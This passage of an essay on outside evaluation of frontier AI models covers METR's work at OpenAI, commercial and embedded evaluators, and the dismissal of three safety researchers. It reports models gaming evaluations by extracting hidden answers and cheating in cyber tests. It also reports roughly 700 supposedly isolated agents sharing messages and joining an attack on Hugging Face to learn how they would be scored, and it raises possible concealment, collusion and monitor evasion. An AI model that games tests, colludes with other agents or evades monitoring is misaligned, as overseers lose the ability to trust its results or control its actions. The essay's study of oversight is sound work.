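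However, METR (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The warning is useful because an evaluator's good relationship with a developer doesn't guarantee that it could later publish a damaging report.

The Sol evaluation also shows why outside testers who don't need a developer's money may still need its data. METR tried to estimate the length of tasks that Sol could complete half the time, measuring length by how long the tasks take skilled people. But Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the answer, and the result depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated.

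| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours (95% range: 5 to 40) |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours (95% range: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these estimates reliable. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on long-term trends in AI and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. Even after repeating METR's tests, a second evaluator could not check that conclusion without OpenAI's scores.

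### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's third arrangement with OpenAI followed the July attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August. It is one of the most detailed public accounts of an outside investigation at an AI company.

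METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation. The investigators would establish which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour.

The agreement excluded several questions that matter for preventing another attack. METR did not examine how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. The Decoder reports that the full investigation METR recommends, which would cover the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

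**Access.** OpenAI chose the records for METR's first two visits by searching for signs of the intrusion, which produced about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions. METR pointed out that the records were incomplete, and OpenAI provided a much larger set for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

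METR then checked whether the larger set was complete. It picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. From this it estimated that well over 95% of the relevant messages came from agents in its records. Some transcripts had gaps, so METR had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. This was a sensible check on data that a company had selected, and far better than accepting OpenAI's assurance that the records were complete.

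The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had shared more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI's test would score them.

Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident, and made errors that METR didn't notice for some time. METR saw no specific case of Sol lying but could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A different developer's model would have been a safer choice for at least part of the analysis.

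METR followed its usual policy of refusing payment but accepting free credits, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Credits are less tempting than a fee, but METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI assistance, so it still needed something valuable from the company it was investigating.

Refusing fees also doesn't stop an evaluator from wanting to be invited back. METR writes that it knew a damaging report might discourage developers from asking outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. In the earlier condition for honest reporting, *L* therefore has to include lost access as well as lost fees, and METR's policy removes only the fees.

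OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private report contained more than 100 quotations from the models' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an adequate explanation, and it reported no such removals apart from those it described in the text. Future agreements should also allow such a statement, because it lets readers know when missing information might have changed their understanding of the findings.

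The agreement gave METR no power to require changes at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own report on the incident, but METR did not see it beforehand and had not agreed to check its claims. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, also can't order airlines to follow its recommendations. However, it has the legal power to demand evidence, it publishes its own conclusions, and airlines do not decide which questions it may ask.

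### Evaluators that developers hire

OpenAI describes three kinds of outside work: testing a model independently, reviewing OpenAI's own methods, and having subject experts try the model on realistic tasks. A methods review can improve OpenAI's tests, but it doesn't show that the company ran them properly.

Commercial evaluators can do substantial technical work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes three sets of tests, including attacks on current software and hardware with no deliberately planted weakness. Irregular thanks OpenAI for making the depth of its evaluation possible. Like METR, Irregular needed OpenAI's cooperation to do the work well, whatever the financial arrangement.

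Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture is meant to create a full-service evaluation business. Kalkar and colleagues list it among the arrangements in which the developer commissions and pays for the evaluation. Accenture's size could ease the shortage of evaluators, and it depends less on any one large client than a small testing company does. But the team that works for Anthropic could depend on Anthropic for its success within Accenture. The team's independence will be hard to judge without the contract, and Brundage and colleagues say the public can rarely see the terms on which developers grant access.

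The table compares the three types of evaluator on the seven variables.

| | UK AISI | METR at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Unreleased models and special configurations, by agreement | Transcripts, messages and nine researchers; no direct search of OpenAI's systems | Depends on the contract |
| Time | About four months for one project in 2025; varies | Six days on site | Depends on the contract |
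| Choice of evaluator | Developers agree to take part | OpenAI agreed to admit METR | Anthropic |
| Payment | UK taxpayers | METR's donors, plus OpenAI's free credits | Anthropic |
| Publication | AISI, within its agreements with developers | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | Depends on the contract |
| Back-checks | No legal requirement | No legal requirement; METR sampled OpenAI's records | No legal requirement |
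| Consequences of a bad finding | The developer decides | OpenAI decides | Anthropic decides |

### The effects of limited access and time

Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers limit outside evaluators' access to model details (Charnock and others, 2026) and that evaluators face extremely short deadlines (Stosz and others, 2025). They conclude that these limits make it hard for evaluators to reach confident findings.

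An evaluator who sees only a model's answers may not know whether the model has recognised that it is being tested. In its published evaluation of Sol, METR could read the model's raw reasoning and found that it often reasoned about the evaluation environment. Without that access, METR would have had less reason to doubt Sol's good behaviour.

Short deadlines limit how many times evaluators can run a test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a simulated 32-step break-in at a company, which GPT-5.5 completed in two of AISI's ten attempts. If its true success rate was 20%, an evaluator with time for only three attempts would have had about a 51% chance of seeing no successes. Even with ten attempts, two successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

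Time and computing power also affect what a model can do in each attempt. AISI found that giving agents more computing power changed both how capable they appeared and how fast AI seemed to be improving. A rushed or poorly funded evaluation is therefore likely to underestimate a dangerous ability. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need time both to run the tests and to read what the models did. A developer that gives an evaluator only a few days has a weak basis for claiming that its model passed, though more time would not guarantee a correct answer.

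### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access", after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had made a similar promise. Both companies would let people from outside organisations work inside them as "embedded" evaluators.

Embedded evaluators could address several weaknesses of the Hugging Face investigation. They would not have to negotiate access after an incident, and they could watch how a company uses its most capable models before release. METR argues that outsiders need deep access to internal systems to find out whether models are learning to evade monitoring. An ordinary pre-release test cannot provide that access.

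Evaluators' limited access was the main complaint about OpenAI's November programme, and Kalkar and colleagues report tensions over whether evaluators can publish what they find. They worry that evaluation on the companies' terms will become normal and make it easier for the industry to capture its evaluators.

The worry about capture is reasonable, since an evaluator who shares an office with a company's staff for months may come to see problems as they do. But it is a better reason to rotate evaluators and settle the publishing rules before they arrive than to keep them out, because outsiders who never enter the company can miss more. METR's arrangement with the four developers is a good starting point, because the companies could protect confidential evidence but could not edit the conclusions.

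### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In the week of 28 September, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. The dismissals came about five weeks after METR published its report.

The employees dispute the company's reasons. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

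Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI denies retaliating against three employees it fired. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report from the US broadcaster NPR, the company says all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that their violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI said in an internal memo that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment to NPR.

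The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership asking it to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models and protect open discussion between internal and external researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations. In the online newsletter post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi argues that the dismissals will discourage others from speaking out, regardless of whether the alleged violations occurred.

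The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not disclose without exposing confidential information or the employees' private conduct. But the dispute shows a problem with any access that depends on interviews. Many employees will say as little as possible if they are unsure what they may tell an evaluator and could lose their jobs for guessing wrong.

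Clear written rules would protect both sides. Before an investigation, the company and the evaluator could list what information employees may share and name someone who can quickly decide difficult cases. A law could add protection from retaliation and let employees appeal a dismissal to someone outside the company. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to personnel, but that access would be much less useful if employees were afraid to answer questions.

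### What public status changed

UK AISI's public status has some advantages. Taxpayers fund it, so it does not need fees from the companies it tests. AISI also argues that government evaluators are better placed to use national security information. A private laboratory might know how to test whether a model can attack a power grid without knowing which weaknesses hostile governments are already trying to exploit.

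Being a public body did not give AISI a right to test models or delay their release. It also made AISI's access to models a diplomatic issue, because the US government treated sharing a model with AISI as sharing it with a foreign government.

For AISI, CAISI and METR, the ability to publish has depended more on politics and contracts than on whether the evaluator was public or private. AISI and CAISI are both public bodies, but AISI published a critical finding about Astra in September, three months after the Trump administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. METR's publishing rights changed from one agreement to the next while it remained a private non-profit.

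Evaluators can test some models without the developer's permission. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with publicly available weights. A private evaluator with enough computing power could have done the same. But testing that starts after the weights are public comes too late to influence the model's release.

### What nobody has compared yet

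No published comparison isolates how an evaluator's institutional form affects the quality of its AI evaluations. AISI, METR and Irregular have tested different models, or the same model in different ways, with different access and budgets. If AISI finds a problem that Irregular misses, the reason could be AISI's public status, but it could equally be a better test or more time.

A fair comparison would give a public and a private evaluator the same versions of several models, the same information, and the same time and computing power. Researchers could add known faults to some models and count how many each evaluator found and reported. They would also need to vary who could edit the reports, because an evaluator might find a fault and be unable to publish it. With so few evaluators, researchers would still learn more about particular organisations than about public and private bodies in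 general.

Legally compelled evaluation has barely begun, since the European Commission's enforcement powers are only months old and the Illinois audits have not started. Almost everything known about outside evaluation therefore comes from cases where the developer agreed to it. The most informative case would be a developer refusing access and the Commission insisting, since AISI and METR cannot override a refusal.
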